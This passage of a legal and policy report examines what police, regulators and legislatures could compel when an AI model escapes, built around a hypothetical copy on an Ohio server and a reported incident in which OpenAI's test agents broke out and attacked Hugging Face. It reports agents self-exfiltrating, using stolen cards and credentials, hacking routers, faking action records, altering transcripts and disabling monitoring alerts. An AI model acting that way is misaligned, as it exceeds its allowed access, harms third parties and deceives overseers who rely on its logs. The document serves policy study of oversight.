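| Legal tool | What it would get in Ohio | What the government must show |
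|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | The company keeps existing records and files for 90 days, renewable for another 90 | Nothing |
| Subpoena | The customer's name, payment details, and login times and addresses | Relevance to an investigation |
| Court order for records | Other non-content records, such as the addresses the server contacted | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
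| Search warrant | Stored content, including the weights | Probable cause to believe that it contains evidence of a crime |
| Wiretap order | Content in transit | Probable cause to believe that an individual is committing a serious offence, and that other methods have failed or would fail |

The preservation request is the most urgent, because whoever controls the server could wipe it in minutes. The company can comply by copying the disk, but the police can't look at the copy until they have a warrant.

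For step 3, a federal prosecutor can issue a subpoena without asking a judge first, acting on behalf of a grand jury, a group of citizens that investigates possible crimes. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the company would have to comply unless there was no reasonable possibility that the records would be relevant. It would have to hand over the payment details and login addresses that it could have refused to give the developer.

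The Act still lets the government obtain some stored content with less than a warrant. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and the Justice Department now generally gets one for all stored content. A judge can also forbid the company from telling its customer about the demand, which would be important if the copy reads the account's email.

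Recording the addresses in live traffic (step 6) requires a pen register order. If an ongoing attack on a computer amounts to a felony, the Justice Department can start recording at once and apply for the order within 48 hours. Recording the content requires a wiretap order, for which the judge must find probable cause that "an individual is committing, has committed, or is about to commit" an offence. The police don't need to know the individual's name, but on a plain reading the individual must be human. For internet traffic, the offence must also be a federal felony, which excludes the basic offence of unauthorized access.

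### Remote search warrants

Police don't usually need to hack into a rented server, because they can serve a warrant on the hosting company and its staff can copy the disk. A remote search is more useful when police don't know where a computer is or when no cooperative company controls it. Until December 2016, federal magistrate judges could generally approve searches only within their own districts, so police had nowhere to apply for a warrant if they didn't know a computer's location.

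Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41(b)(6) changed this. A magistrate judge in any district where activities related to a crime may have occurred can now approve a remote search of computers elsewhere in two situations:

- The district where the computer or data is located "has been concealed through technological means".
- The police are investigating a violation of the damage provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the computers "have been damaged without authorization and are located in five or more districts".

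The first situation would cover the search for the second copy in the running case, since the copy in Ohio hides its connections behind a hacked router. With a judge's approval, the police could plant software that reports the address of whatever machine opens it. If that machine turned out to be abroad, the US warrant would give them no rights under the other country's law. The second situation would arise if the copy had broken into home routers across the US. Neither situation covers the server in Ohio, because its location is known. A judge in that district could issue an ordinary warrant allowing officers to log in with the password from the developer's logs (step 5).

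After a remote search, officers must make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant to the person whose property they searched or whose data they copied. They may send it electronically, and a judge can let them delay doing so. Senator Ron Wyden tried to block the rule before it took effect. He objected that one judge could approve the hacking of a vast number of computers, many belonging to people criminals had already hacked.

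Police who enter a computer under a valid warrant do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Subsection 1030(f) exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of federal, state and local law enforcement and of US intelligence agencies. The exemption does not grant authority to search, so an FBI agent who tried a password without a warrant, consent or an emergency could not rely on it. It doesn't mention private companies, though one working under the FBI's direction might argue that its work was part of the agency's activity.

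### Two FBI clean-up operations

The FBI has already used remote warrants to delete files from strangers' computers, which is the most drastic part of step 7.

In early 2021, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into tens of thousands of email servers running Microsoft Exchange. They left web shells, small files that would let them back in, on many of the servers. Most owners had dealt with the problem by April, but hundreds of servers in the US still had web shells. On 9 April a magistrate judge in Houston issued a warrant that let the FBI connect to each web shell, copy it as evidence and instruct the server to delete it. The FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the hackers in or search for other malware. The judge allowed the FBI to notify the owners afterwards. It emailed those whose contact details it could find and asked internet providers to tell the others.

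The second operation removed PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese government used to control other people's computers. Sekoia, a French security company, had taken over the internet address from which one version of PlugX received its instructions, and found that the program had a built-in command to delete itself. Because of the legal risk, Sekoia decided not to send the command to strangers' computers itself, and offered to help governments do it. French authorities accepted, and the FBI joined the operation. Between August 2024 and January 2025, under nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, the FBI deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the US. The FBI tested the command beforehand and said that it did not affect legitimate functions or collect the content of anyone's files. The owners again learned afterwards, through their internet providers.

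Critics of the Exchange operation objected that the FBI had entered victims' computers without asking, and that a faulty command could have damaged a business's email. An owner who never received notice of the operation might also have left the underlying flaw unfixed. A legal objection is that Rule 41 lets officers search for and seize property but doesn't mention repairing computers. The government answers that malware is property used in a crime, and that copying and then deleting it is a way of seizing it. No owner appears to have challenged either operation in court, so no judge has decided the point after hearing both sides.

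These operations are good precedents for removing an escaped model from many hacked machines if the FBI can identify the files exactly and has tested a way to delete them. In the PlugX operation, it met both conditions and also controlled the channel through which the malware received commands. A running model might have hidden other copies or might react to an attempt to delete it. For the single server in Ohio, serving a warrant on the hosting company would be simpler and less likely to damage other customers' data.

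### Is a break-in by an AI a crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" commits its offences, and federal law defines that word to cover individuals and organisations such as companies. An AI is neither, so it cannot commit them. The developer could be guilty of the basic offence only if it intentionally accessed the victim's computer.

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring charges under the current Act for hacks like the one on Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, told Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*,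 that an agent may intend something but that it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* reaches a similar conclusion about financial crime. In its example, an AI agent wrongly concludes that spoofing, a banned trading practice, is legal and starts spoofing. No human knowingly breaks the law, and staff who fail to catch the mistake are at worst negligent, which is not enough for a conviction.

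At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested taking any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like an indictment with a confession in it. The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also changes the legal question. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee intentionally commits at work for its benefit. That is because the law attributes the employee's state of mind to the company, but no court has done the same with software.

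Cohen and colleagues argue that recklessness may be enough, because one version of the damage offence applies when a person "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". A company that tests a model's hacking skills with safeguards turned off and some connection to the internet could be disregarding a known risk. The argument's weakness is that recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

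Their two precedents do not quite fill this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program spread out of control and crashed computers across the country. He had not intended the crashes, but he had written the program to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a software update that Porsche had sent on purpose but that had unintentionally damaged a car's system. OpenAI wanted its agents to break into practice targets, so a prosecutor would have to stretch that intention to cover Hugging Face.

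A developer's position gets worse with each incident. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company could say it didn't know its models might do this. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes a break-in that nobody anticipated as the hardest kind to prosecute, but adds that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change that. Courts treat wilful blindness as a form of knowledge. Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), this means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Carelessness is not enough, but a developer might meet that standard if, after its agents had escaped from a test, it kept running the test and stopped reading the logs.

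Neil Chilson, of the nonprofit Abundance Institute, told a House committee on 2 December that the incidents came from human decisions, because people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, quotes him as saying that the law can require such operators to take reasonable care. But failing to do so is negligence, which usually leads to a lawsuit rather than a prosecution. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks. Bailey doubted that this would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

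### How much evidence is enough to begin?

These arguments are about what prosecutors would have to prove at trial, but investigators need much less to begin. Under the Attorney General's guidelines, the FBI can open a preliminary investigation on information or an allegation that a federal crime may have occurred. A grand jury may investigate on mere suspicion, or just to satisfy itself that nobody broke the law. Even a search warrant requires only "a fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime, as the Supreme Court put it in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983).

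In the running case, police could easily justify an investigation at the start. Somebody or something used a stolen card, hacked a router and probably took a valuable file. People often steal data from companies, but no one has ever confirmed that a model copied itself out of its owner's systems. So a judge could reasonably find a fair probability that a human was involved, and issue a warrant for the server. Even if the model rented the server alone, a human may have stolen the card details and sold them to it.

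The justification could weaken as investigators learn more. If the developer's logs showed the model copying itself out, with no sign of a human, an officer asking for another warrant would have to tell the judge and would need a different theory of the crime. The police could then have less power over a confirmed escape than over a suspected theft.

The most likely alternative theory is that someone at the developer knew what was happening or was wilfully blind to it. The server in Ohio could hold evidence of that, so the police might still get their warrant. But the developer would then be under investigation itself, which gives it a reason to consult its lawyers before calling the police for help.

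### What the FBI and the Justice Department have said

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order published in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and other criminal laws when people use AI to "illegally access or damage a computer". President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. A developer running a test is using AI, but the order covers only illegal access or damage, so the existing intent requirements still apply. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a victim cannot use it to make the FBI investigate.

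FBI Director Kash Patel took a narrow view when Hawley questioned him at a Senate hearing on 15 September. He called the autonomous attacks "the new frontier", but said that, given its resources, the FBI needed to pursue people who created models that go rogue "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the government should not punish people who create something lawfully if a criminal then takes it and changes it. When Tucker reported this on 24 September, the FBI had not announced any investigation of the incidents.

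Patel's remarks would not rule out an investigation in Ohio if a thief took the weights, since the thief would be the criminal. If the model left on its own and its developer had created it lawfully, the case would seem to fall outside the FBI's priorities. But Patel was talking about how to use resources and whom to punish, and did not claim that the FBI lacked the power to investigate.

On the same day, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department would investigate "anybody associated with AI" who violates criminal law, but that its role was not to regulate AI (Reuters, *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations*, 2026). He also said that the Department had already charged people in many cases involving AI (Anadolu Agency, *ABD Adalet Bakanlığı, yapay zekayla bağlantılı suçları soruşturacağını açıkladı*, 2026). On 27 September, after news that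 agents had targeted government websites, he rejected calls for new laws and argued that existing ones were sufficient (Bacall, *AG Blanche rejects calls for new AI laws*, 2026).

In November the Department of Justice set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement against AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). On 3 December it announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI (Department of Justice, 2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that, under this guidance, unplanned behaviour by an AI does not in itself create criminal liability, but wilful participation and wilful blindness count against a company. Under the guidance, telling an AI to follow the law does not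 prove that a company's controls work, but detecting a problem early and reporting it counts in the company's favour.

The guidance gives developers a reason to report an escape quickly, but it offers them no immunity. It covers whether to bring charges but does not address whether the FBI would search for an escaped model that nobody sent out on purpose.

### If nobody suspects a crime

A few powers don't depend on a suspected crime, but each would cover only part of an investigation.

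In an emergency that puts lives at risk, a hosting company may voluntarily give police data, and police may sometimes search without a warrant. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court let officers enter a home to help someone who was seriously injured or about to be. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it generally required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone but accepted that an emergency, such as a bomb about to go off, could justify an exception. By analogy, police might be allowed to enter a server remotely to stop a copy of the AI that was disabling a hospital's equipment. They could not use the emergency to search for other copies once the danger had passed.

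**Consent.** The owner of a hacked computer can invite the police to search it, so a victim like Hugging Face could give the FBI its logs and let agents examine its servers. A rented server is more like a hotel room, which the police can't normally search just because the manager agrees. In *United States v. Cunag* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that even a guest who got a room by fraud keeps some right to privacy until the hotel takes steps to repossess the room. This is another reason for the hosting company in Ohio to cancel the rental first. The Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches belongs to people, so the copy has none, but the police can't be sure in advance that no human is using the server. The Stored Communications Act would still limit which customer files the company could hand over.

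**Civil injunctions.** The Justice Department can ask a court to stop certain crimes without charging anyone. In April 2011 it sued 13 John Does who ran Coreflood, a network of infected computers used for bank fraud. The court let the government replace the network's control servers with its own, which sent infected machines in the US a command to stop running the Coreflood program. The FBI later deleted the program from some machines, but only where the owners had agreed in writing. Ten years later, in the Exchange operation, the FBI relied on a warrant instead of the owners' consent.

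An injunction like this could stop a network of copies that took orders from a central server. But the two laws the Department used, 18 U.S.C. §§ 1345 and 2521, apply to a "person" who is committing fraud or illegal interception, or is about to. Under these laws, the government can act without a prosecution, but it still needs a human or a company that is breaking the law.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a special court approve surveillance and secret searches inside the US for intelligence purposes. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power, such as a foreign government or a terrorist group, or an agent of one. In investigations of international terrorism or foreign spying, the FBI can also use a national security letter to demand basic customer details from communications providers without a judge's approval. Investigators might be able to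 use both powers if a foreign intelligence service had stolen the model's weights, but neither would obviously cover a model that no government controlled.

The Posse Comitatus Act generally bars the military from enforcing civilian law inside the US unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Congress has authorised military cyber operations in response to attacks by foreign powers, including operations "in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. These authorisations do not cover a copy of a rogue AI running on a server in Ohio with no foreign government behind it. The military could still lend the FBI equipment and expertise. If an attack were severe enough, the President might claim a constitutional power to defend the country, but no court has ruled on whether that power would extend to an AI acting alone.

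### British and Dutch police powers

British police can hack into a computer to prevent harm even if nobody has committed a crime. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a chief constable can issue a warrant for "equipment interference" to prevent or detect serious crime, or to prevent death, injury or damage to someone's physical or mental health. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must normally approve the warrant first, or within three working days in an urgent case. If a copy of the AI on a British server were disabling hospitals, the police could act without deciding whether a human was responsible. If it were only using a rented server, they would have to show that they were dealing with serious crime.

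Dutch law is closer to requiring a human suspect. Since 2019, prosecutors with an investigating judge's authorisation have been able to order police to enter a computer remotely in serious cases. Police may then copy data or make it inaccessible. But the power covers only computers that a suspect is using. The police don't have to know the suspect's name, so they could probably enter the household's router if a thief were relaying traffic through it. If the copy were acting alone, there might be no suspect, in which case police would have to ask the household for permission.

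## What can regulators, state attorneys general and legislatures compel?

Regulators, state attorneys general and legislative committees can often demand information from a company without first suspecting anyone of a crime. In the running case they would probably start with the developer, whose logs might show when the weights left, which passwords the copy had and which server it contacted first. But the developer may not know where the copy went after that.

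### California's investigation and lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). State law lets him subpoena documents and testimony before he sues anyone. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), California's Supreme Court compared this power to a grand jury's. But if a company refuses, he has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, and the company can object that the request is too vague or covers irrelevant material.

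California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it tested them. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. The complaint describes similar attacks by OpenAI's agents that have since been identified, including some on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

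OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The counts may differ partly because they include different things, and some of the incidents may have been minor.

The state learned little about the individual incidents. It accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation by refusing to give details of every incident the company knows about. OpenAI allegedly answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI replied to a subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. That presumably describes only one of OpenAI's replies.

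OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

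The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers harms to rights shared by a whole community. It wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company it controls. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

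Even full cooperation might leave gaps in the evidence, because a subpoena cannot produce log entries that an agent prevented the system from writing. According to Boone, the complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) adds that METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

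### What a regulator can ask a hosting company

An attorney general can also subpoena companies that are not accused of anything. In the running case, Ohio's attorney general would be better placed to do this than California's, because one state's subpoena does not automatically bind a company in another state. The Stored Communications Act also allows subpoenas authorised by a federal or state statute, so the hosting company might have to give a civil investigator the same basic customer records it would have to give a grand jury.

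Federal regulators have similar powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer written questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In 2025 it used this power to question several companies about AI companion chatbots. It could also use it to ask hosting companies how they detect AI systems that rent servers with stolen cards.

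The disk in Ohio is harder to reach, because getting its contents generally requires a search warrant, which civil regulators usually can't obtain. They could refer the case to the police, who would have to explain what crime they suspect. A regulator could also require the developer to hand over the password from its logs, but using the password would be a search, and the regulator would need separate authority for that.

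A public body can act most quickly by asking a company to keep its records, as state attorneys general did in their August letter to OpenAI. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 of them took part, led by Iowa's, and that the letter also covered the agents' use of other accounts and services. Such a letter is not a court order, but judges can penalise a company for destroying evidence it should have expected to need in a lawsuit.

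### Letters and subpoenas from Congress

Members of Congress began by asking OpenAI to provide information voluntarily. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of colleagues in requesting details and logs from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies replied, but the Office of Congressman Casar (2026) said neither had been transparent enough. In a second letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs or counted its models' earlier escapes onto the internet. He also asked what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took, and whether OpenAI had shared anything with law enforcement. An investigator looking for an escaped copy would especially need to know what had happened to the credentials, since a copy could use them to get into other systems.

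Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, requested a list of every website and other channel that OpenAI's agents had used to coordinate, along with a description of every incident in which agents escaped containment (Blumenthal 2026). The list would be even more useful for tracing, because it would tell outsiders which server logs to ask for. But he made the request by letter, and an individual member of Congress has no power to compel an answer that way.

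Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, has stronger powers. He opened an investigation on 9 September and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and provide a wide range of documents (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). He wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind executives' decisions (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He also complained that the outside reviewers OpenAI had invited had seen too little. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

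Hawley's subcommittee then held a public hearing on 30 September. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Hawley argued for strict liability for developers and that Chris Painter of METR called for companies to disclose more about their models' abilities and incidents.

Hawley's letter was a request, but Senate committees and subcommittees can subpoena documents and witnesses. If a company defies a subpoena, the full Senate can vote to refer it to the Justice Department for prosecution or to ask a federal court to order compliance. Either route can take months. A congressional subpoena also needs a legislative purpose. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court repeated that Congress may not use subpoenas for law enforcement. Hawley's questions about how OpenAI tests its models clearly relate to possible laws, but a subpoena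 to find out who rented one server in Ohio would look more like law enforcement.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, more direct powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and other information from the company (Article 91);
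- evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model and its source code, if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk (Article 92);
- require the company to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93);
- impose fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

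The Commission can fine a company without court approval for giving incomplete or misleading information or refusing access to a model. This power gives OpenAI a much stronger reason to answer fully than the penalties California is seeking.

These powers would help with only part of the running case. Evaluators could study the original model and learn to recognise its writing or habits when it breaks into a system. But Articles 91 and 92 apply to the model's provider, and do not let officials search the Dutch router or a hosting company's servers. Withdrawing the model from the market would not stop an escaped copy either, since nobody is selling it.

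By mid-October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI's agents broke out during tests, and one of the two models they ran on was an internal research model. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test environment, so its tests fit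 that definition poorly.

The argument is weaker for models that a company already sells. The other model in the July incident was an internal version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission could say that the incident revealed a risk in the commercial version, or that the company failed in its continuing duty to secure a model on the market. It could therefore, with some confidence, demand information about an escaped copy of a commercial model, but it might have no power over the developer of an escaped model that was never released. This is odd, because unreleased models may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. The exclusion limits only the AI Act, so Europe's hacking and data protection laws would still apply.

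### When a developer must report an incident

An investigator can demand information only after learning of an incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the most compute-intensive models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

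Under SB 53, the theft or exfiltration of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Two broader categories also count. One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escaped copy that ran on a rented server without causing harm would be reportable only if it had deceived its developer while escaping, in a way that showed such a risk.

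The July incident might have qualified under the deception category. Casar notes that investigators found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter transcripts to avoid detection. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. Whether the agents' behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is debatable. The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law.

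New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter deadline. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in 2025 expressly mentioned the "escape" of model weights, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

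Neither law expressly authorizes the office that receives the reports to search the developer's computers or anyone else's. California's office has to review the reports and may pass them to other agencies. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report, and could use his ordinary subpoena power to find out more.

Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds a yearly independent audit for large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might notice an incident that the company missed or chose not to report, but a yearly audit is far too slow to find a copy while it is still running.

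Europe's rules come closest to covering an escape itself. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including self-exfiltration. A company could still argue that the Act's research exclusion exempts it from reporting the escape of an unreleased model.

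Short deadlines also achieve little if a company doesn't understand what it has seen. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May, almost two months before the company linked its agents to the attack. OpenAI says it did not grasp the implications at the time. A 72-hour deadline that started in late May might have prevented the July attack, while one that started on 20 July could only have sped up the response.

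### The federal bills

Congress is considering three major proposals on the most advanced AI models, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) says that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

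Evaluators inside a company could help considerably in the first hours after an escape. They might see the developer's logs without waiting for a subpoena, and their presence would make it harder for the developer to decide alone what to disclose. Liability would also give developers a reason to look for a missing copy before it did more harm. But none of the measures just described would give officials the power to inspect a hosting company's servers or hardware, or to enter a stranger's router.

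If Congress added a power to inspect hosting companies, it would probably have to let them object first. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotel owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before being punished for refusing. The Court accepted that police could guard a register while the owner's objection was pending. A law could similarly require hosting companies to preserve a server's disk immediately, even while they contest who may read it.

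## What changes when the AI is running in another country?

Congress could let inspectors into a hosting company in Ohio, but neither it nor a US judge can give them a right to enter a router in the Netherlands. If a US judge approved a remote search of that router, the FBI agents who carried it out would be obeying US law but could be committing computer intrusion under Dutch law. The US might also be violating the Netherlands' sovereignty, which includes the exclusive right to exercise state power on Dutch territory.

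### Does a remote search violate sovereignty?

At least one country has treated a remote search by foreign police as a crime. In 2000 the FBI invited two Russian hackers to Seattle for a fake job interview, recorded the passwords they typed and used them to copy files from servers in Russia. A US judge admitted the evidence and held that Russian law did not apply to what the agents had done, but in 2002 Russia's security service opened a criminal case against one of the agents for hacking.

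Governments broadly agree that police may not search a building abroad without the host country's consent. They disagree about whether officers need that consent to search a computer abroad from their own country. One view is that the search happens where the machine is, so it needs the consent of the country whose laws protect the machine's users. The opposing view is that the officer never leaves their own country, and that data moves between countries so easily that its location is a poor guide to which country has a real interest in it.

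Governments also disagree about state hacking in general. France said in 2019 that another state's unauthorised entry into French systems may violate its sovereignty. The UK said in 2018 that it saw no specific sovereignty rule for cyber operations beyond the existing ban on intervening in another state's affairs. The Dutch government told its parliament in 2019 that sovereignty is a binding rule online, but that opinions differ on when a cross-border search for data counts as using police powers abroad.

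The argument for allowing remote searches is strongest when nobody knows where the computer is, because the police can't ask for consent without knowing which country to ask. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* notes that electronic evidence may be in "foreign, multiple, shifting or unknown jurisdictions". In 2015 the FBI used one warrant from a judge in Virginia to identify visitors to Playpen, a hidden website for child abuse images, and the FBI's software reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Other governments made little public protest. They may have thought the search was lawful, but they may instead have been unaware of it or unwilling to defend the site's users.

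Dutch police may continue a remote search if they can't reasonably find out where the computer is, but once they know it is abroad, they are normally expected to ask the other country for help. This rule seems workable for finding the second copy in the running case. Investigators could use a marker to learn which country the copy is in, and would then have to stop and ask that country for help.

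Sovereignty restricts governments, not companies. A developer that entered the Dutch router on its own initiative would risk prosecution in the Netherlands but would not violate Dutch sovereignty. If the FBI directed the developer to do it, international law could treat the entry as an act of the United States.

### Requests to other governments and companies

The traditional way to get evidence from abroad is mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to collect the evidence under its own law. It is slow. In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, found that replies usually took between 6 and 24 months. Several newer channels are meant to be faster:

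| Channel | What it can obtain | Usual time | Must the conduct be a crime in both countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Anything the other country's authorities can lawfully collect | 6 to 24 months | Often, especially for searches |
| Preservation request under the Budapest Convention | A freeze on existing data for at least 60 days | Hours or days | Not for hacking offences |
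| Article 32 of the Budapest Convention | Public data, or stored data with consent | As long as it takes to get consent | No |
| Second Additional Protocol (direct request to a provider) | A customer's identity | 30 days | Not normally |
| US CLOUD Act agreement | Stored or live data from a provider in the other country | Days or weeks | No, but the crime must carry a maximum of at least three years |
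| EU production order | Stored data from a provider operating in the EU | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Sometimes, for content and most traffic data, but not for serious computer crime |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Electronic evidence of serious crimes | Untested | A country may refuse if it isn't |

Dual criminality, the requirement that conduct be a crime in both countries, is a particular problem if an AI acted alone. Suppose Dutch police want the disk in Ohio. A US court can issue a search warrant for a foreign case only if the conduct would be punishable by more than a year in prison under US federal or state law. Dutch law treats people as intending a result if they knowingly accept a considerable chance of it, so a Dutch prosecutor might accuse the developer of intrusion for running a model it knew could well break out. US hacking law has no clear equivalent, so the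 US court might refuse the warrant. The request would be much more likely to succeed if the police reasonably suspected a human thief.

The US, the Netherlands and Germany are parties to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026) puts the total at 82. Russia and China have not joined. Each party has a 24-hour contact point, so the FBI could quickly ask the Dutch authorities to have the internet provider preserve its records while a formal request is processed.

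Article 32 lets police in one country obtain some data in another without asking its government. They may read public data stored anywhere, including the German wiki's pages and edit history. They may also obtain data stored in another country that has joined the Convention if someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees voluntarily. The wiki's operator could give the FBI its private server logs, if data protection law allows it, and the Dutch household could let the FBI read any log stored on the router. But the Convention's committee advises that hosting companies normally can't consent on behalf of their customers. Article 32 also doesn't cover live traffic, so the FBI would need Dutch police to monitor the router, or the household could record the traffic itself.

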